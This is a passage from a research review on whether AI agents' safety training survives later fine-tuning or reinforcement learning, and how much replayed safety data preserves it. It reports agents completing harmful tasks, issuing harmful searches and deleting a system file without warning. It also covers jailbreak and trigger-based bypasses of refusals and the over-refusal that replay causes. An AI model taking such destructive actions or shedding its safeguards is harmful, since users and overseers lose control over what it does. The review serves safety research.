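The persistence was (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48), or about 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 90%. The average was also 84% with β = 0.1, although individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. Larger adapters gave averages of 80% and 92%.

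Persistence varied more with the choice of evaluator. With β = 0.05, the published scores imply a persistence of about 102% with Qwen 3 32B as the evaluator and 72% with GPT-5 mini. The two groups of models were also trained on different pairs, so the gap may not come from the scoring alone.

### Whether the second stage was too weak

Plaut is sceptical that the result can be explained by ineffective helpfulness training, but has not ruled it out. The scores give this explanation some support. Helpfulness training alone did not change average helpfulness. After safety training, it raised average helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62, recovering only 18% of the drop from 2.21, and removed a similar share of the safety gain, about a sixth. Helpfulness training that taught the agent more might also erode more of the safety gain.

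In the reverse order, with safety training second, almost none of the difference in helpfulness survived, with average persistence scores of 11% and 4%. This is evidence that the method was strong enough to undo earlier training, but it only shows that the safety pairs were effective, and the helpfulness pairs may have been less so. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated across the recorded attempts, so preferring the more helpful attempt put little direct pressure on the agent to be reckless. A coding stage that rewards speed could create more of that pressure.

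Two other features of the design probably helped the safety training persist. Both stages used the same 72 training tasks, so the agent kept meeting the situations in which it had learned to be careful. The coding agent's second stage, by contrast, might never include a production database it could reach. The second stage also used the safety-trained model as DPO's reference, which discouraged large changes. Plaut points out that the first stage was restrained in the same way relative to its own starting model and still moved the models much further, so the reference cannot fully explain the persistence.

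The study covers one benchmark and one training method, and the agents never learned from rewards for their own actions. It is good evidence that later training does not always erode safety, but developers cannot use it to estimate how much safety would be lost during a long stage of on-policy reinforcement learning.

It also found that safer models were less helpful across all the training methods, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation. This happened even though the data included models such as GPT-5.1 that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, and even when the pairs rewarded both. Replay that preserves caution might also preserve this loss of helpfulness.

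### Agents that learned their tasks and refused less

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found much larger losses. They trained models for a single pass on recorded examples of ordinary web navigation or code writing, with no harmful examples or safety data. They then gave the agents 63 harmful tasks on simulated websites, such as buying illegal goods or sharing stolen files, and 2,085 harmful tasks that involved running dangerous code.

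| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
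| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

In one of the paper's examples, a trained agent deleted the system file that holds a computer's user accounts, without checking or giving a warning.

The rise in completed harmful tasks overstates how much the models forgot. An agent that can barely use a website will fail at harmful tasks too, and training made these agents more competent. Qwen's web agent completed four times as many harmful tasks after training, while refusing slightly more of them. For Llama, the percentages correspond to 24 more harmful web tasks completed and 15 fewer refused. The lost refusals can explain at most 15 of those 24 completions, and greater skill most likely explains the rest. The exact figures may be unreliable, because another table in the paper reports 76% of harmful web tasks completed,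 and no refusals, for what appears to be the same agent.

Most of these models had few refusals to lose, since only three of the eight starting points refused about a fifth or more of the harmful tasks. Llama on web tasks and Gemini on coding tasks lost most of their refusals, while GPT-4o mini kept nearly all of its refusals.

The lost refusals were fairly easy to restore. Before training, every refusal by Llama on the web tasks had begun with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues made the trained agent begin its replies with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. Longer openings, chosen by a search procedure to balance refusals against ordinary success, raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on the web and 45 on code, and lowered ordinary success by about two points. The trained agents' internal activity also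 continued to respond to harmful words in the request. Training seems to have changed how the agents began their replies more than what they could recognise, so a modest amount of safety data might be enough to restore the refusals.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Hahm and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared this with reinforcement learning, which caused far less forgetting. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The fine-tuned models imitated correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The other models used GRPO with verifiable rewards, where a program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average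 drop on the others, both in percentage points.

| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
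| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model had little effect, except when Llama trained on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison within a group, learned less but forgot almost as little. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers did not help if they were all generated before training began. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. But fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

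A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why. They used one bell curve for a model's old knowledge and another for the new task. Fine-tuning penalises the model for giving too little probability to the new examples, so it stretches the model's distribution to cover them and can draw probability away from the old curve. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own outputs. When the model also had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one towards the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while fine-tuning reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. When the model had only one curve, fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task lay far from anything the model already did.

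On-policy training disturbs behaviour outside the new task less, so the probability of a deletion the model has learned to avoid should drift more slowly. But it does not correct whatever drift remains.

Chen and colleagues warn that learning from other agents' experience is riskier than learning from a model's own samples. This matters for replay because recorded deletions usually come from other agents. In their experiments, though, the model imitated such data throughout training. Replaying penalised logs as a small share of the training data would have a different effect, which they did not measure.

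They included two safety benchmarks among the tasks that measured forgetting, but published only the average across all the tasks. With five such tasks, a ten-point fall on one safety benchmark would lower the average by two points, and a gain on another task could cancel it.

### A search agent that still refuses but searches less safely

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) tested safety under verifiable rewards more directly in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They took Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and trained them with PPO or GRPO to answer harmless factual questions using a search engine. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched the correct one.

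Training changed refusal scores on harmful requests, the usual measure of safety, by less than one point out of 100 for both Qwen and Llama. The trained models typically turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. The exception was a Llama model that still issued harmful searches in 57.1% of cases when it had web access, despite its high refusal score.

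Yang and colleagues then used a diagnostic trigger that made a model start searching before it could refuse. The trained models issued repeated harmful searches, while the original models more often rephrased the request safely. They report that the safety of the searches fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama, relative to the original models. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did. Safety declined over 200 training steps as the models got better at answering questions.

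The size of that loss is hard to interpret. In a separate experiment on the original models, apparently with the same trigger, Qwen's searches scored 36.1 out of 100 and Llama's scored 27.6. Scores that low cannot fall by almost 70 points, so the reported figures must be relative falls or include the effect of the trigger itself. Each configuration also had only one training run, though the effect went in the same direction in all 16.

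Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the two training stages. The reward is higher for searches that closely match the question, but the earlier safety training had taught the models to reword harmful questions. To counter this, the researchers found a direction in the original model's internal activity that separates harmful searches from harmless ones, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when a search moved in that direction. This restored safety to its original level with little loss of accuracy, although they tested it only against the same trigger.

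This remedy needed only ordinary questions. Adding 8,000 harmful requests, which resembles replaying dangerous situations without the recorded actions, worked about as well. Training on harmful requests alone, with no reward for correct answers, left the models unable to search properly. Ordinary questions were enough because about one in ten of the searches they prompted already fell on the harmful side of the direction and received a penalty. Ordinary coding tasks may not include harmless actions that resemble a database deletion, in which case the same penalty would rarely apply.

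*SafeSearch* (2025) also trains search agents, using reinforcement learning that rewards safety and usefulness together. Plaut cites it as evidence that training for helpfulness can reduce safety even without adversarial data. These studies are a reason not to assume that a prohibition will survive reinforcement learning just because general skills do.

### What could account for the different results

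The studies may disagree partly because they measured different kinds of safety. Hahm et al. and Yang et al. gave their agents requests that they should refuse, and a refusal often depends on the first few words of a reply. Training an agent to begin every reply with an action displaces those words. Plaut's agents mostly had to handle legitimate requests carefully, by checking the facts or asking the user. Those habits also help an agent do its job, which Plaut suggests may be why they survived. The database example resembles both cases, because asking for confirmation is a useful habit but the harm can depend on a single command.

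Reinforcement learning is gentler than imitation, but its effect on safety also depends on what is rewarded. Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers on tasks that gave the model no reason to behave less safely. Yang and colleagues rewarded behaviour that conflicted with the earlier lesson, and safety declined even under on-policy training with a small penalty for departing from the original model. For a coding agent, whether the new reward favours shortcuts may therefore matter more than which algorithm the developer uses.

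A longer or more aggressive second stage should also do more damage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that became harmful on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The models mastered the coding task before the wider harm appeared, so stopping early avoided most of it. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The insecure code was itself harmful, so these figures do not carry over to harmless tasks. Length also can't be the whole explanation, because Hahm and colleagues found their losses after one pass through the data, and Plaut also used one pass for each stage.

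### Why average scores miss a rare action

None of these studies measured whether one specific, rare action came back, and its return may not show up in an average safety score or in average reward. Suppose an agent scores 3 on every ToolEmu task, then begins to do something that scores 0 in one episode out of 1,000. Its average falls by 0.003, which is too little to show in scores reported to two decimal places. But if the action is deleting a production database and the agent used to do it in one episode out of a million, it is now a thousand times more likely.

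Scores on broad benchmarks can also change independently of how an agent behaves. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several models trained on different sets of agent recordings declined by similar amounts on general tests of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and dangerous knowledge, but differed clearly in their tendency to take harmful actions as agents.

A larger test might not solve the problem, because Plaut, Hahm and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all had their trained models choose the most likely token at every step. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it hides any action that is not the model's first choice. If the decision depends on one token, an agent's chance of deleting the database could rise from one in a million to 40%, and the agent would still never delete it in the test as long as asking the user remained more likely. A developer who deployed the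 agent with random sampling would then see deletions that the test could not have shown. Sampling many replies to each task, or reading the deletion command's probability directly from the model, would catch the change earlier.

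## Fine-tuning experiments: how much safety data must be replayed, and of what kind

The experiments that come closest to measuring how much replay is needed use safe responses, not recorded catastrophes. A typical replay example is a harmful request followed by a refusal, which the model learns to imitate while it trains on a harmless task. All of this training is supervised, so the model never acts on its own or receives a reward, and none of these experiments tests replaying a negative trajectory in reinforcement learning. But supervised training takes little enough compute to repeat many times with only the safety data changed, so these experiments measure the effect of the amount of replay well.

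### Imitating old answers or matching old outputs

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado distinguished two ways replay can use the same stored examples. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions, on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. To each task's 5,000 examples they added the same 500 replay examples, about 9% of the total. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer.

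The loss had three parts:

$$L=\text{CE}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\text{CE}_{\text{replay}}+\alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x_r),z_r\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for imitating a given answer. The last term is the mean squared difference between the current model's logits on a replayed example, $f_\theta(x_r)$, and the starting model's logits on the same text, $z_r$. Setting β to 1 and α to 0 gives supervised replay, in which the model learns to imitate the stored answers. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives output matching, in which the model learns to reproduce the starting model's logits for every possible token rather than the stored answers.

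Output matching is a form of dark experience replay (DER). In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) designed DER for networks that learn from a stream of data with no clear boundaries between tasks. They stored logits at many points during training, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored them once, before the first task.

The table gives the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Attack success is the share of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model carried out. The other columns show over-refusal on 500 especially difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench and on 250 easier ones from XSTest. Other language models judged all the answers.

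| Model and method | Attack success | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral, output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
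| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama, output matching | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Without replay, both models refused fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. Output matching largely preserved the starting models' behavior, including their faults. Mistral still carried out almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Supervised replay raised refusals well above their starting level. It made Mistral safe, which it had not been before, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. For Mistral, supervised replay therefore served as new safety training as much as it protected the existing training.

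The task scores did not reflect this drawback. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four methods. A developer who tested only harmful requests and task performance would have judged supervised replay an almost complete success.

Without replay, the models lost more safety in some task orders than in others. Llama's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to only 10.4% when it trained on the science questions first, but finished at 47.7% on average when those questions came last. A short test of one task can therefore badly underestimate the loss over a long sequence. With both kinds of replay, Llama's rate stayed at or below 2.1% in all six possible orders.

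A smaller test on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with one task order, produced the same contrast. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 15.4% without replay, but ended at 1.2% with supervised replay and 2.1% with output matching. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was already 79.0% at the start and rose to 91.6% with supervised replay and 82.4% with output matching.

### Why the 9% counted for more than it seems

The replay examples influenced training out of proportion to their number because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the replay loss separately from the task loss and then added the two with equal weight. Gemma trained on four examples at a time. With a 9% replay share, about 32% of these groups contain at least one replay example, and in those groups the replay loss has as much weight as the loss on all the task examples together. Replay therefore carries about 24% of the total weight over the whole run,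 and larger groups would raise that figure.

The model also saw each of the 350 refusals nine times, because the researchers made three passes through the data for each of three tasks. Some of the over-refusal may come from this repetition and weighting, and the same 500 examples might have caused less of it with fewer passes or a lower weight.

The mix of requests in the buffer also mattered. When the researchers used half harmful and half harmless requests on Mistral, with imitation and output matching combined, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first order and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second. For a coding agent, the harmless half would consist of logs in which deleting something was the right thing to do, such as clearing temporary files at the user's request.

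But the buffer always held 500 examples, so the experiment cannot tell whether 100 would have been enough or 2,000 would have been worse.

Over-refusal can also occur without replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight updates after training and uses no stored examples. On Llama, it lowered attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 11.1% to 43.7%.

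Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also examined how the models refused. Earlier work had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls much of its refusal behavior. Removing this direction from Llama eliminated 71% of refusals after output matching but only 6% after supervised replay. Supervised replay may have taught Llama to refuse through a different internal mechanism, although they caution that they looked at only one layer. A developer who monitors the original direction to assess safety could wrongly judge a model safe or unsafe, because supervised replay moved Mistral's direction about as far as training without replay did, yet one of the two resulting models was far safer than the other.

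### Output matching and rare actions

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared DER with five other continual learning methods. They imagined a company that trains a model to be safe and then fine-tunes it on a customer's data, which may include harmful examples. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. DER preserved safety better than the other five methods and several defences designed for language models, and the models still learned their tasks.

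One of the other methods, A-GEM, also stores safety examples but does not train on them directly. It computes the update that the task data calls for, $g_{\text{user}}$, and the update that would reduce the loss on the stored examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{user}}\leftarrow g_{\text{user}}-\frac{g_{\text{user}}^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

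If the step is small enough, the update then leaves the loss on the stored examples unchanged. A-GEM can therefore keep the model from becoming less safe, but it never makes the model safer. Alssum and colleagues note that it can work poorly when the two updates point in very different directions.

DER could be better suited to catastrophic actions than CLEAR because it compares logits, whereas CLEAR's imitation term compares probabilities. CLEAR's term barely changes when a deletion's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, but the same rise moves the deletion's logit by 6.9, which is a large error under DER. Suppose drift raises the logit by 0.001 per step, as in the earlier toy model, and output matching pulls it back by 0.05 for each unit it has moved. The two balance when the logit has risen by 0.02, and the deletion's probability then settles at about 1.02 in a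 million, compared with 200 in a million for the ratio-weighted negative.

In practice the pull would be much weaker, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the squared error over every position in the response and every token in the vocabulary. The one token that begins a deletion therefore contributes very little. A developer could give that position and token extra weight. Neither team tested DER on a rare action, and the method would help only if the agent had already learned the prohibition well when its logits were stored.

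### How the effect changes with the amount

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5. Adding a few hundred safety examples, or about 3%, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

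In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Anh Pham and colleagues used the same safety data but varied the amount in smaller steps. They again used 20,000 ordinary instructions, but with Llama 2 7B, and tested the resulting models on SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts strengthened with attack techniques.

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) varied the share of safety data from 0 to 30% while keeping the total number of training examples fixed, so safety data replaced task data. The models had already had safety training. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B during training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, when tested on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak.

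| Experiment | Model | Safety data as share of training | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 0.5% to 9% | Substantially lower at about 3% | Rises at high shares |
| *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* | Llama 2 7B | 0, 0.5, 1.2, 2.4, 4.8% | Attack success: about 58, 39, 14, 9, 7% | Rises with the share |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0, 10, 30% | Harmful responses: about 23, 1, 8% | Not measured |
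| Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B | Fixed-size buffer | Attack success lower than without replay | Higher than without replay |

The over-refusal result for Alssum and colleagues comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's account of the work. Fine-tuning without replay reduced over-refusal in Mistral and Llama, so a method that only preserved the models' original behaviour would show more over-refusal by comparison. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that DER made the models more cautious than they were at the start.

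In Pham and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from the first few hundred examples. Fifty examples, a share of 0.25%, lowered attack success from about 58% to 51%. Going from 100 to 250 examples cut it by 24 percentage points, but going from 500 to 1,000 cut it by less than two. Each added example lowered attack success about 50 times less in the second range than in the first, while over-refusal kept rising.

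These two dose curves may show how much data it takes to teach refusal alongside an ordinary task, rather than how much it takes to prevent forgetting. The models that Bianchi and colleagues used had no safety training to lose, and the same seems to be true of the Llama 2 model in the later experiment. Preventing forgetting may take less data. When Pham and colleagues added 50 random safety examples, the base version of Llama 3 had an average harmfulness score of 2.09 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the version with earlier safety training scored 1.28.

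The rise in harm at a 30% share is harder to explain. Fang and colleagues cite a theoretical limit on the loss of safety, part of which is proportional to 1/λ. Here λ = r/(1 − r) is the weight on the safety data relative to the task data, and r is the share of safety data. As the share goes from 10% to 30%, 1/λ falls from 9 to about 2.3, yet harmful responses rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. On a second set of mathematics problems, they rose from 0.6% to 4.5%. Fang and colleagues suggest that so much auxiliary data adds noise, which makes it harder for the model to recognize what is unsafe.

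Their sampling method may offer a simpler explanation. They tried to draw half of the safety data from requests that the model had originally answered unsafely, with the answers corrected, but such requests usually made up less than 10% of the supply. A 30% share of safety data needs three times as many of these requests as a 10% share. If those requests ran out, most of the additional data would have been requests that the model already handled well.

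### Which safety examples help

Fang and colleagues' main question was where the data should come from. Developers seldom publish the data from a model's original safety training, so anyone who adapts an open model has to find a substitute. The researchers generated theirs with the model itself, prompting it to recall a request it had refused in each of 38 areas, such as theft or cybercrime, and then to respond to that request again. They removed duplicates and irrelevant requests. When a separate safety classifier marked an answer as unsafe, they prompted the model to refuse and stored the refusal instead.

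The next table compares this self-generated data with two public safety sets, Aegis and BeaverTails, at a 10% share. Each figure is the percentage of harmful responses across four test sets, and the figures after fine-tuning are averages over five training tasks. Only OLMo 2's developers had published the original safety data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | Self-generated |
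|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | – | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | – | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | – | 13.68 |

Self-generated data worked about as well as OLMo's original data and better than the public sets in all cases but Mistral with Aegis. BeaverTails badly damaged three of the four models, even though Fang and colleagues had removed every response that its creators had labelled unsafe. Depending on the examples, the same 10% share could cut Llama's harmful responses to a tenth or multiply them by five.

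Pham and colleagues' work suggests that the problem with BeaverTails was that many responses labelled "safe" go along with a dubious request in an inoffensive way, which can teach the model to comply. They sorted safety data by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In tests with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They then took harmful requests from BeaverTails and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the unsafe responses as refusals. At every dataset size they tried, this version led to lower attack success than the responses BeaverTails' creators had labelled safe.

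Covering many kinds of harm also helped. With 150 examples, the attack success rate was 27.4% when they were chosen at random, 23.4% when they were chosen equally from each category of harm, and 20.4% when only refusals were used, again spread across the categories. With 500 examples, the gap between the first and last methods was less than one percentage point, so careful selection matters mainly when data is scarce. In the paper's abstract, the best result is a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data, but that reduction matches a test with 100 safety examples and 20,000 others, which is 0.5%.

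Of these experiments, Fang and colleagues' comes closest to testing stored negatives, because it compares ways of handling the model's own unsafe answers. Llama 3 gave harmful responses 6.28% of the time without replay and 5.91% when they replayed its self-generated answers unfiltered. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, which prevented about half of the rise from the starting level of 3.73%. Replacing the unsafe answers with refusals lowered it to 0.58%. Most of the benefit therefore came from pairing requests the model had failed on with better responses.

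A developer could treat the deletion logs in the same way, keeping each log up to the deletion command and replacing that command with a request for confirmation. The agent would then learn to imitate the safe continuation, and the loss would never include the deletion. For OLMo 2, which rarely answered unsafely, it made almost no difference how unsafe answers were treated, so the value of corrected failures depends on how often the model fails.

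Fang and colleagues measured task accuracy but not over-refusal, which corrected failures are the kind of data most likely to increase. In one of their examples, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. The classifier counted this as a failure, and the procedure then taught the model to refuse, though many people would consider the original answer reasonable. Accuracy mostly changed by less than one point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a pronoun-resolution test, with large differences between runs.

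### Why refusals are quick to learn and quick to lose

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that the effect of adding safety data often doesn't last because training on stock refusals teaches a model to give nearly the same answer to every harmful request. They call this an outlier mode, meaning a narrow pattern that would have been improbable under the original model and that depends little on the request's content. In their sample of 1,000 harmful requests, about half of Llama 3's replies began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening in replies to ordinary requests appeared about 1% of the time.

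The researchers then trained a model to answer every harmful request with the same sentence, which was either a refusal or something unrelated to the request. The model learned both sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also used them on new harmful requests, so learning the fixed refusal resembled memorising an arbitrary string. At the start of training, the fixed refusal produced a gradient eight times as large as that of a natural response that explained what was wrong with the specific request.

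To test how long the effect of safety training lasted, they fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe responses. They then trained the models on another 10,000 harmless instructions with no safety data. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after each stage.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary replies from an instruction-tuned model | Natural responses |
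|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49 → 75 | 47 → 64 | 29 → 59 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 → 87 | 18 → 73 | 11 → 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42 → 80 | 38 → 69 | 35 → 61 |

Natural responses gave the safest model at both points, but the evidence that they last longer is weaker. Qwen's rate of harmful responses rose by 30 percentage points after training on natural responses and by 26 after training on fixed refusals. The two rises were almost equal for Mistral, and only Llama clearly kept more of what it had learned when trained on natural responses. Responses to which the original model assigned higher probability tended to last longer, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model but only 0.28 across all models.

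Preference training did not prevent the loss of safety. After DPO on safety preference pairs, a Mistral model gave harmful responses to 0.06% of the test requests, but this rose to 75% after the second stage of training. The decline in safety was far greater than Plaut found in tool-using agents, whose second stage used the same tasks on which they had learned to be careful.

The safety data in these experiments appeared only in the first stage, so the results are not evidence against replay. They suggest why replay in the second stage can work with so little data. If refusing is one simple pattern, a few examples can restore it, much as forcing responses to begin with "I can't" restored refusals in Hahm and colleagues' web agents. This simplicity could also explain over-refusal, because a response that depends so little on the request can easily spread to harmless requests. However, in Zhang,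 Abdullah and colleagues' test on Llama 3, natural responses led to about as much over-refusal as fixed refusals did.

### What dose to expect for a rare action

Safety-data shares between 1% and 10% recur throughout this work. Where researchers simply mixed safety examples into the training data, a share of about 2% produced most of the gain, and doubling it added little. The two experiments at about 9–10% also worked, but one gave its replay examples extra weight and the other found more harm at 30%. Over-refusal increased wherever it was measured, except with output matching, which mostly preserved the model's initial level. In a coding agent, over-refusal would mean stopping to ask before every harmless clean-up.

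A developer could start from these figures, but there are several reasons to expect a different answer for a rare deletion. One is that training an agent to imitate a safe response changes it most when that response is unlikely. If the agent can only ask or delete, and deletes with probability p, then it asks with probability 1 − p, so training it to ask is the same as unlikelihood training against deleting. In the toy model, the probability of deleting rose to 2% with that loss, even with a replay at every step. Supervised replay could therefore cut a 50% failure rate to 1% and still be unable to hold a failure rate at one in a million.

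The tests were too small to distinguish a failure rate of about 1% from zero. A model that refuses all 240 HarmBench requests could still have a true attack success rate above 1% on similar requests. An agent would be unusable if it deleted a production database in 1% of the sessions where it was able to.

Caution with data is also less uniform than refusal. A model can refuse hundreds of different harmful requests with the same opening words, so each replayed refusal reinforces all the others. Caution with data depends on the situation, and can mean checking which environment a credential belongs to, making a backup, or reading a script before running it. The agent also has to recognise the danger partway through a legitimate task, without a harmful request as a cue. A few hundred examples may therefore cover caution with data much less fully than they cover refusal.

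A percentage is also a poor measure of how much replay a long stage of reinforcement learning needs. In the toy model, the outcome depends on the strength of the replay relative to the drift. The on-policy training that Chen and colleagues studied caused much less forgetting than imitation, so a smaller share might be enough, unless the new reward favours recklessness. A fixed share also repeats each example more often as the stage gets longer. With 400 deletion logs and 200,000 coding episodes, a 2% share would use each log about ten times, and a 10% share more than 50 times, compared with nine times for each example in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. At that point, collecting logs of new kinds of accident may help more than raising the share.

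## Experiments with old rollouts in language-model reinforcement learning: do stale negatives still teach?

No published study appears to have replayed recorded catastrophes as penalised examples while a language model learned something else by reinforcement learning, and then measured whether the model still avoided them. The closest experiments replay the beginnings of unsafe responses and reward the model for recovering from them. Most of the other evidence on old negatives comes from mathematics problems, search tasks and puzzle games, where researchers reuse old rollouts (the responses or episodes that a policy has generated for training) because generating new ones takes a lot of compute.

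### Replaying the start of an unsafe response

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The goal is for a model to return to a safe answer even after its reasoning has begun to go along with a harmful request. A guard model labels each token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe. If it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe, the researchers cut the reasoning off at the first unsafe token and store it with the prompt. Later rollouts start from this stored text, and the current model generates the rest. The reward is 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 otherwise, and refusing a harmless request also earns 0.

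The loss covers only the tokens that the current model adds to the stored text. The added tokens are fresh, so the method avoids the shrinking importance ratios that weaken an old negative. However, because the training never penalises the stored text, the experiment does not test whether a recorded negative can still lower the probability of the action it contains.

The researchers trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. They compared their method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which they ran on the same prompts without stored text. They also compared it with RECAP, which starts some rollouts from a fixed set of unsafe beginnings. The table shows how often each model stayed safe on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) from the WildJailbreak collection.

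| Model | Before training | DAPO | RECAP: fixed unsafe beginnings | Self-ReSET: the model's own recent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

The models still answered at least 96% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and their mathematics scores held steady. In a harder test, the reasoning drifts towards harm too gradually to notice easily. With Self-ReSET, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model recovered in 23.5% of these cases and the Llama-based one in 37%, while no other method exceeded 10.5%.

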